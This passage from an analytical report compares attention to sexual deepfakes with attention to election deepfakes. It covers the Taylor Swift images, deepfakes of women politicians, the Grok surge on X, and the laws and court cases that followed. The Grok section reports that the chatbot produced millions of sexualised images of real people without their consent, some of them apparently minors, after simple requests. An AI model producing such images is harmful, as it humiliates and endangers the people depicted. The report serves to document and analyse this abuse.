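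Politicians reacted quickly. On Friday the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images alarming and said that weak enforcement by platforms disproportionately hurts women and girls. The following Tuesday senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Associated Press's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* (2024) called Swift the "most famous victim" of a problem that technology platforms and anti-abuse groups had struggled to solve.

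The White House responded to the Swift deepfakes within two days, while the women at Seoul National University waited about three years for an arrest. Officials in Spain and South Korea also acted within days once the Almendralejo and Telegram cases became public, although none of those victims was famous. Swift's fame mattered before officials got involved, because it made the publicity automatic. The girls in Almendralejo had depended on one victim's mother to publicize their case.

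Gal Gadot and many other early victims were also stars, but no White House spokesperson had to answer questions about the deepfake videos of them at a briefing. Those videos were on a specialist forum and pornographic sites, where people had to look for them, while Swift's images appeared in ordinary feeds on a general social network. The comparison is imperfect because Swift in 2024 was more famous than Gadot in 2017, and image generators had become a major news story in between. Still, it suggests that a famous victim draws officials' attention mainly when people come across the abuse without looking for it.

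### Politicians as victims

Sexual deepfakes of women politicians should have been an obvious subject for anyone worried about AI and elections, because the victims have high status and the harm can affect who governs. Stephan (2025), in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, a report for the American think tank New America, argues that debates about AI and democracy largely overlooked this abuse, while the media gave extensive attention to fakes that might disrupt elections. The evidence from 2024 mostly fits her argument. Kapoor and Narayanan's review of election deepfakes mentioned non-consensual images as a real danger but did not pursue the subject, though the Alan Turing Institute did raise the abuse of candidates.

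Warning signs appeared before deepfakes existed. In a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, 42% said they had seen extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of themselves on social media, including doctored nudes. Several participants said such abuse was normal and they had to get used to it. A victim who expects the answer "so what?" has little reason to report abuse, so some of the warning was lost before it reached any journalist or official.

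Between February and June 2025, Stephan searched English-language news stories, incident databases, academic papers and think-tank reports, and collected 100 cases from 14 countries. Only three of the victims were men. At least 42 of the cases happened at critical political moments, such as campaigns and the weeks before a vote. Stephan takes the timing as a sign of political interference, but it may also reflect her heavy reliance on news stories, since journalists write more about politicians during campaigns. She warns that her cases cannot show how common the abuse is.

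One of her cases closely resembles what forecasters feared in 2018, when they warned about fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory speeches. Before the 2016 American election, a Reddit account linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, posted a pornographic video that falsely showed Hillary Clinton in a sex act. A copy on an American pornographic site got 250,000 views. Because the video was pornography, it fitted poorly with the idea of a political deepfake as a false statement that voters might believe.

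Many of these fakes were not meant to convince anyone. Stephan describes several that humiliated their targets even though viewers could easily tell they were fabricated. But people can still come to believe such fakes. Months after crude fake nudes of the Ukrainian parliamentarian Svitlana Zalishchuk circulated on Twitter, a journalist asked her whether she had really run naked through the streets of Kyiv.

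Politicians also have professional reasons to stay silent. Cara Hunter was weeks away from the 2022 election in Northern Ireland when a pornographic video with her face on it began to spread on WhatsApp and social media, where she says it was shared thousands of times. She had to decide whether to deny it at once, which could have told many more voters that it existed, or wait until people had voted. Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, stayed out of public view for days after a fake of her appeared, and hesitated before going to court.

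Sabrina Javellana, a young city commissioner in Florida, did not seek re-election after she became a target of sexual deepfakes, although she was confident of winning. Her case is the clearest political effect in Stephan's report. The fakes used photos posted to her personal Instagram account three years before she took office. She made her accounts private, changed how she dressed in public and stopped walking alone at night. The volume of material overwhelmed her, and she could not afford a lawyer to pursue each person responsible.

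Deepfakes seem to have changed who held Javellana's seat by driving her out of it, without fooling any voters. The evidence is her own account of why she left, which is better evidence than anyone has for the effect of the Slovak recording. Forecasters who looked for altered vote totals would have missed this effect, since her name was never on the ballot again.

### Counting the fakes of legislators

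In December 2024, a month after the presidential election, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, published the first measurement of how often members of Congress appear on deepfake sites. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that the group found more than 35,000 mentions of such imagery, depicting 25 women and one man. The group's own announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, calls these "instances" in the text and "pieces" in the headline. Several pages can mention the same video, so the number of separate fakes may be lower than 35,000, and the count of 26 victims is more reliable.

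USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024) took its headline from the same study. The data included only one male victim, and a second would have cut the ratio to about 35. Either figure shows that women are the main targets.

A researcher who worked on the Congress study has since used a custom search engine to examine about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. Writing for EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, the researcher argues that sexual deepfakes are a grave threat to democracy because they distort who takes part in public debate.

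The German think tank Agora Digital Transformation published two larger European counts in the autumn of 2026. The first covered 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union, according to Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026). It identified 138 women and nine men as targets, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. The second, published on 5 October, checked up to 200 web domains and identified 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, from seven of its eight political groups. Women hold a little under 40% of the Parliament's 720 seats, so about one in six of its women were identified, much the same as in Congress.

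The European figures need more caution than the American one. Agora counted politicians who were "targeted by or associated with" these sites, which includes some whose names only appeared on sites or in search results connected to nudify tools. An operator can put a famous name on a page to attract visitors without having any fake of that person. The number of members with a sexual deepfake online may therefore be lower than 50, though such a search cannot find images that people share privately.

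No single fake of a legislator had drawn as much attention as the Swift images, but these studies counted thousands of scattered pages, which gave the press one news event to report without reproducing an image. On the day Agora published its second study, Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, posted that such images made women in politics louder and more determined. Members also wrote to the European Commission, which replied that an EU ban on tools of this kind would apply from December. The EU had already agreed on that ban, so the study cannot have caused it.

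Prominence did help victims once someone told them about the deepfakes. The Markup reports that most of the imagery of members of Congress came down quickly after researchers shared their findings with those members. Less prominent officials fared worse. When at least 16 Australian civil servants learned that a colleague had made sexual deepfakes of them, police said they could not charge him because he had kept the images on his phone and the law covered only sharing.

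Legislators can also draw attention to the abuse themselves. The Democratic Women's Caucus in the US House of Representatives publicised an appeal by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, alongside survivors of the abuse, to pass the DEFIANCE Act. Few other victims can make their own case to lawmakers.

The politicians' cases suggest that attention doesn't depend only on the victim's status, because these women were prominent and their abuse still got little notice for years. The cases don't show whether it went unnoticed because it was sexual or because it was out of public view, since most of the images were both. Grok provides a better test because the harm was again sexual, but anyone on X could see it.

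### What users could do with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users on X could reply to someone else's photo, tag Grok's account and ask it to show the person in a bikini. Grok would then post the altered picture in the conversation, where anyone, including the person pictured, could see it. The Independent dates the new editing feature to 29 December 2025. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

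People could get sexual images from Grok without technical skill or a trick to get round a filter. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) looked at 50,000 posts that tagged Grok for any purpose. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. In some examples, teenage girls had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and men replied asking for sexual versions.

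Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images, about a third of them politicians, and concluded that the vast majority probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. The public figures included Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### How many images

Three groups published estimates within a month. The third, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation.

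| Source | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random from 4.6 million | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million |

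All three used AI to classify the pictures. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and a second to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and found similar proportions. The center's result is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women and covered a slightly longer period. It also used a broad definition that included underwear and swimwear.

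Other figures from the same weeks differ far more. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reported. At the low end, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an estimate by the detection company Copyleaks of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while the New York Times total works out at about 140 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and the estimate covered only images the company observed on the day the surge began.

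None of the three large estimates is a count of victims. Some people appear in many pictures, and the classifiers could detect what a picture showed but not whether the person in it had consented. Musk's bikini picture, for example, would count as sexualised under the center's definition. But strangers made most of the requests to Grok, so most of the sexualised images of real people were probably made without consent.

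The most quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate based on 101 pictures in the center's sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of very young-looking women and girls in minimal attire among 20,000, mostly from before the peak. That rate is lower, but across 4.6 million images it would still mean about 7,000 such images.

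Conger and colleagues cite research on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its height in 2023. Grok posted far more sexualised images than that in an average day, although the totals are not equivalent because a video takes more work than a bikini edit.

### How xAI responded

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the earliest response, a post from the chatbot's own account about "lapses in safeguards" that were being urgently fixed. Chatbot-generated text is a poor substitute for a statement by the company responsible. On 3 January Musk held users responsible, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Three days later X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without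 mentioning the images.

On 8 January X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. About a week later, X said it would stop anyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothes. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January, though users could still get pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

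The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could make far more explicit material in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the app and website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in filings for its stock-market listing.

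### What the investigations have produced

Governments reacted faster to Grok than they had to any earlier nudify tool. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, two days after the surge began. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a case. California's attorney general followed on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. By contrast, the first government lawsuit against nudify websites came in August 2024, five years after DeepNude appeared.

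Results have come much more slowly. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) reports that some of the national bans ended after the company added safety measures. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised" when it opened its case. The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December.

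Ofcom's case was also open at its latest update, in October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom set aside questions about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue.

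In the newest cases, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection law. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes Virginia's argument that weak safeguards were a selling point. The state cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replies that it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, but this is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests had worked.

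The Commission's case depends partly on X's own threat model. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did name generative AI in general as a source of risk, shortly before the danger appeared in Grok.

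### Why Grok got attention so quickly

Unlike the images from earlier nudify tools, Grok's were public, numbered in the millions, and came from a company that regulators could reach. Neither the victims' status nor the type of harm can explain the response to Grok, since most of the victims were unknown and nudify tools had been doing the same thing since 2019.

Unlike in the Swift case, researchers could sample the pictures, because Grok posted them publicly. AI Forensics published its first figures on 5 January, four days after its sample ended. Nobody can sample images in a private group chat this way. Nudify sites may well have produced more images in total, but no one outside the companies can count them. In SARF's terms, victims and researchers sent the signal at almost the same time, and newspapers passed it to regulators along with the researchers' figures.

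The company mattered as well. Few people would recognise the names of the businesses behind nudify sites, while xAI belonged to the richest man in the world. The involvement of a high-status person may have drawn attention here after all, though he was the accused rather than the victim. Regulators also had new powers. Ofcom's rules on illegal content had applied only since March 2025, so a similar flood of images in 2020 might have caused as much outrage but led to fewer investigations.

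Attention centred on publicly visible images. X restricted Grok's public account within about two weeks but left the private tools running. Regulators' powers are similarly limited. Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, and AI Forensics points out that the EU's platform law did not cover Grok's website and app either. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, opens with a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour, or a girl they know, without clothes. Marsh writes that sexual deepfakes on X go well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into them.

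## Which deepfake laws were passed, and when

Regulators could pursue only parts of the Grok affair because legislators had given them limited powers. New laws are among the ripple effects that SARF describes, and they are easier to measure than most because each has a date and a text. American states did not pass laws on election deepfakes earlier or in greater numbers than laws on sexual ones, which suggests that their legislators did not share the forecasters' priorities.

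### The first laws

The first state law dealt with sexual images. Virginia added deepfakes to its "revenge porn" law in 2019, according to *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, a tracker run by the government relations firm MultiState. This made it a crime to spread a sexual deepfake of someone in order to coerce, harass or intimidate them. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists a Texas law passed that June, which made it a crime to create a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In October, California passed two laws. One let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, and the other banned deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election unless they carried a disclosure.

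Texas fits the thesis of misplaced attention well. It acted on election deepfakes first and did not make sexual deepfakes of adults a crime until 2023, although in 2019 these were already common and election deepfakes were rare. Virginia started with sexual deepfakes. Its legislature first passed an election deepfake bill in February 2025, and the governor vetoed it and its companion bill a month later.

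Congress, like Texas, addressed political deepfakes before sexual ones. Its first deepfake provisions, in the defence authorisation act of December 2019, concerned foreign governments' use of the technology, and a 2020 law supported research on detection. It passed nothing on sexual deepfakes until 2025. The early measures mostly ordered studies, so legislators risked little by passing them, but the choice of subject suggests that Congress wanted to know more about the political danger than the sexual one.

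### How the laws spread

Most states waited years after 2019 to pass deepfake laws. The 2023 figure for election laws below comes from Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and the 2023 figure for sexual deepfakes counts the states that MultiState names. The later figures come from three publications by Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American politics: *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, and Ryan's update, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026).

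| Date | States with election deepfake laws | States with sexual deepfake laws |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | 5 | At least 9 |
| January 2025 | 21 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 28 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 33 | 48 |

From 2023 on, more states had laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes at every date in the table. The gap was even wider among the laws states passed in the first half of 2025, with 42 on sexual deepfakes and eight on political ones. This is strong evidence that state legislators did not ignore the abuse. Ryan also reports that 87% of state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, so legislators were late with both kinds. The surge came after image generators had become widely available, in the year that began with the fake images of Taylor Swift and the fake phone call from President Biden.

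Counting states exaggerates how well the law protects adult women, though. Only 36 of the 48 states cover both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. Wisconsin's law, for example, protects only minors, according to 404 Media. Sexual deepfakes were also easier to legislate on, because most states already had a law against sharing real intimate images and could amend it with a few words. The number of these amendments may therefore reflect how easy they were to make as much as how concerned lawmakers were.

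The thesis has more support when the dates are compared with the harm. By late 2023 undressing websites were drawing millions of visitors a month, and most states still had no law on sexual deepfakes. Five states had election deepfake laws by the end of that year, before the Biden call, the first well-known case in the country. Legislators acted on both dangers at roughly the same speed, although sexual deepfakes were already hurting large numbers of people and the danger to elections was mostly a prediction. Election deepfakes therefore got more legislation than their record of harm would explain. This is a much weaker finding than that legislators neglected sexual deepfakes, and there is a fair defence of acting early on elections, since a law passed after a stolen election would come too late.

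### Laws on platforms and tools

Most of the early laws punished whoever made or posted a fake. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or a deepfake. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to offer a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty has applied since May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that state laws remain in force alongside the Act.

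The removal duty begins only when somebody reports an image, so it does little for a girl who doesn't know a fake of her exists. The Act also gives victims no right to sue, though the DEFIANCE Act would add one. Still, Congress has now legislated on sexual deepfakes, but Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that it has not legislated on the use of AI in politics.

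In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an image that only appears to show them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it. These offences took effect in early 2026, after the Grok surge. They would cover a case like that of the Australian civil servants, whose colleague had not shared his fakes. In January, British ministers promised to make supplying nudify tools a crime through a crime and policing bill then before Parliament. That offence is aimed at developers and sellers, whom the creation offence does not directly cover.

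*Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) argues that these laws still deal poorly with blackmail. A blackmailer can frighten a victim into paying or keeping quiet without publishing anything, while the Online Safety Act mainly requires platforms to look for illegal content once it is online. This criticism is sound for platforms' duties but less convincing for the criminal law, because the sharing offence already covers threats and does not require a genuine image.

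The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires people and companies to disclose deepfakes they make with AI, with lighter rules for art and satire. Disclosure does little for victims of sexual deepfakes, but a separate directive from the same year gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such images without consent. In 2026, after Grok was used to make sexual deepfakes, the EU agreed to ban AI systems that produce them, which requires companies to keep such systems off the European market. The European Commission has said that the ban applies from December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will be enforced.

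Minnesota made a similar move at state level, enacting a civil law against nudify technology on 7 May 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office calls it the first of its kind in the country (*Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The combined vote in the two chambers was 197 to 1. These newer laws better fit how the abuse happens because they target the companies behind the tools.

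### Election deepfake laws in court

Election deepfake laws generally either require a disclaimer or ban the fakes outright. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states that ban deceptive fakes even with a disclaimer. Many of the laws apply only in the 90 days before a vote. Both types restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other kind. A state that restricts speech because of its content must usually show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny.

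California was the first state to lose a court challenge to its political deepfake laws. On 17 September 2024 it enacted AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, sued the same day. Within about two weeks Judge John Mendez had blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, published by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls, the judge also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

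Mendez struck down AB 2655 on different grounds, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. He did not rule on free speech. California's appeal was still pending in July 2026.

The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest account of what is wrong with such laws. Hawaii's Act 191 banned the reckless distribution of realistic fakes in election years, from February until the general election, if they risked hurting a candidate or changing how people voted. It mostly exempted broadcasters, and it exempted anyone who added a disclaimer in letters at least as large as the largest text in the image. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's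 Democratic governor, challenged the law, arguing that a label would ruin the satire. The court agreed, quoting Mendez's remark that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

The court accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, and cited research on confusion and distrust. But it found that the state had not used the least restrictive means or shown that existing laws were inadequate. It observed that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while Act 191 punished a speculative "risk" of harm. The record also did not show whether the legislature had considered any deepfake that had damaged an election, in Hawaii or elsewhere. Hawaii's legislators had relied on a forecast, and the lack of realised harm weakened the law in court as well as giving reason to doubt their priorities.

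Other rulings have been narrower. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one former legislator and one political committee, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Minnesota's ban has survived so far. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the legislator who objected had waited 16 months to ask. In a separate case, a judge dismissed X's argument that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law but did not decide X's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Most states' election deepfake laws have not had a full test in court.

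### Objections to laws on sexual deepfakes

xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban was an early court test of a law on sexual deepfake tools. The company sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. The judge also held xAI's delay against it, much as the appeals court had done in the election law case. The ruling kept the ban in force but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

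Laws on sexual deepfakes have a better chance of being upheld than laws on election deepfakes, as a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) argued, because California's election law restricted protected political speech. Before deepfake laws became common, the supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota had upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely to protect privacy. That reasoning only partly applies to deepfakes, because a fake does not reveal real private information about the person in it. But states can point to identifiable victims and need not prove that a fake might disrupt an election.

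Such laws can still be too broad. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 law that banned computer-generated images appearing to show children in sexual acts. Congress replaced it in 2003 with a law covering computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from real ones. The Take It Down Act uses the same word for deepfakes, and Minnesota's definition also depends on whether a person would believe that the body part shown belongs to the victim. A realism test may help these laws survive in court, but it brings back the assumption that a fake does harm by fooling people. The test might exclude the crude fake nudes of the Ukrainian parliamentarian Svitlana Zalishchuk.

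Another objection is that platforms may remove lawful images by mistake. A platform that has 48 hours to act, and legal protection if it removes something in good faith, has good reason to delete reported images before checking them. People could exploit this by reporting lawful pictures they dislike, including political satire. Banning tools is also difficult because general-purpose image software can make sexual deepfakes too, and a developer may not be able to block every request. These are serious problems of drafting and enforcement, but they don't imply that people have a right to publish sexual images of a classmate.

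### A SARF study of 32 legal documents

*Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations* (Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues, 2025) applies SARF to deepfake law. It examines 32 laws, bills, policies and treaties from the G7 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Council of Europe to see whether any dealt with deepfakes that could disrupt the response to a natural disaster, or start or worsen a violent conflict.

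The researchers collected the documents, more than 1,200 pages, in October and November 2024. They searched for words such as "deepfake", used ChatGPT to locate relevant passages, checked the results by hand and grouped the passages into themes. One researcher coded 15 documents and another coded 22, including five that both coded so they could compare their readings.

They found five recurring themes: labelling, duties for platforms, the use of existing privacy and consumer law, exceptions for satire and art, and exceptions for security and the public interest. The approaches differed mainly in purpose. The EU emphasised transparency, while France and Germany treated deepfakes primarily as attacks on a person's dignity or authenticity. The German bill cites an estimate that over 90% of deepfakes online are pornographic or show nudity, which is further evidence that legislators had heard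 about sexual deepfakes.

Only one document, an American bill called the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, mentioned inciting violence or diplomatic conflict, and none had a workable plan for disasters. Tsetsura and colleagues conclude that governments regulate pieces of content but do little to stop false messages from spreading and changing behaviour. They recommend response teams, public education and messages through trusted local sources. This is a sensible use of SARF, though they acknowledge that the recommendations still need testing.

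The study provides little evidence about misplaced attention. It used SARF to look for gaps in the law on disasters and wars, and did not compare any danger's legal coverage with the harm that danger had caused. It also set aside privacy harms as distant from its concerns, and says little about attenuation, the half of the framework most relevant to sexual deepfakes. It attributes the prominence of the word "deepfake" to research on fake news after the 2016 election and does not mention the Reddit forum.

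The sample includes only five American state laws or bills, so it cannot show how often legislators chose each subject. Two of its 32 entries link to the same German bill. The article also says that the United States had not yet enacted a federal law on deepfake harms, although the Take It Down Act had been law for five months when the researchers submitted the article.

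## The risks that developers and researchers list, compared with recorded incidents

Deepfakes may be an unusual case, in which early warnings happened to focus on politics. If forecasters tend to focus on dramatic events in other areas of AI too, experts' lists of AI risks should differ from the harms recorded across the field. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers describe and the harms that the press has reported.

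### Risks from half a million model cards

The risks that developers listed came from model cards, short documents that explain what an AI model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues used a July 2024 snapshot of 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse. Only 64,116 cards had such a section, and most of those still contained the site's blank template. Many others were copies. The researchers kept 2,672 cards with original text, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, and removed duplicates, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

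The team took researchers' views from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and real harms from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. The repository sorts risks into seven broad categories, and the team used GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same seven. GPT-4o classified each item three times, and the team kept only categories that came up at least twice. In a test on the repository's own risks, GPT-4o picked the same category as human labellers 83% of the time.

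Developers wrote mostly about biased or toxic output (44% of the risks they mentioned) and about systems that fail or perform badly (37%). These two categories also cover just over half of the recorded incidents, at 27% and 24%, so the developers' main worries were reasonable. In the other five categories the three sources differ more:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
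|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, that is fair to developers but harsh on researchers, because it makes up 17% of the risks researchers list, not far below its 22% share of incidents. The paper also describes malicious use and misinformation as the largest share of incidents, but together they make up 35%, less than the 51% for bias and system failure.

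The risks researchers list match recorded incidents less closely on economic, social and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers, arguing that these harms build slowly and rarely produce a single event that a journalist can report.

### Kinds of harm and numbers of events

These percentages are hard to compare because a risk list counts kinds of harm, while an incident database counts events. A list that named every kind of harm once would have one entry for sexual deepfakes, however many cases had occurred. Its percentages would not match those in the incident database, even though the list had overlooked nothing.

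A better test is how many experts mention a harm at all. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) notes that 71% of the documents that the MIT repository draws on mention malicious use, so most researchers who listed AI risks had considered it.

The case against developers is stronger but also has weaknesses. For the comparison, Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks on the cards, including copies, so a card that thousands of developers had copied counted thousands of times. About 62% of the models were language models, and someone who publishes a text translator has little reason to warn about fake nudes. Some warnings were too vague to use. The card for one video generator listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but not who might be harmed or how. Developers had become somewhat more alert to malicious use, which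 made up about four times as large a share of the risks they listed in 2024 as in 2022.

The MIT categories are also too broad to separate sexual deepfakes from other misuse. Within malicious use, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence for 7%. The first group includes humiliating or sexual imagery along with financial scams and students' plagiarism, while child sexual abuse material falls under a different category, toxic content. Someone using these categories to allocate money would see a large figure for fraud and none for sexual deepfakes. Rao and colleagues illustrate malicious use with a deepfake scam against immigrants in Canada and a faked political endorsement by the US congressman Rob Wittman.

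*Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) identifies 22 risks and lists, for each, the works that had predicted it and the works that had studied it in practice. The review cites nine works that predicted misleading content and two that predicted sexual images. It cites none that predicted the sexualisation of children's images, although one study had already observed it. More than five years after the Reddit forum opened, specialists in image generation were still writing more about deception than about sexual images.

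The numbers are small, and the review's search began with eight papers. The classification also exaggerates the gap, because at least one of the nine works on misleading content discusses hobbyists who make pornographic fakes. Bird and colleagues classified that work as misinformation, much as the forecasters of 2018 had treated sexual deepfakes as an early example of deception.

### A closer look at 499 generative AI incidents

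Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They selected the incidents by hand from two databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, the second of which covers every sort of AI, including warehouse robots. For each incident, two of the researchers recorded what had gone wrong, up to two harms and up to two groups of people harmed. They practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and then met to settle their disagreements.

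Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%, nearly twice its share in Rao and colleagues' count of all AI incidents. It was the most common cause for every type of output except text, where false statements by chatbots were prominent. An earlier study of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that most were not malicious and that most harmed the person using the system. In the generative cases, most of the harm was to people who had not used the system, such as those shown in fake images without their knowledge.

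Deepfakes were behind most of the malicious incidents in four categories of harm. Cases of lost autonomy usually involved impersonation, such as faking a company executive's voice to order a payment. The political and economic cases mostly involved false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events. The psychological cases were largely pornographic images made of a person without their knowledge, and the financial ones were scams, fraud and extortion. Sexual deepfakes therefore appear regularly enough that anyone who consulted these databases would have found them.

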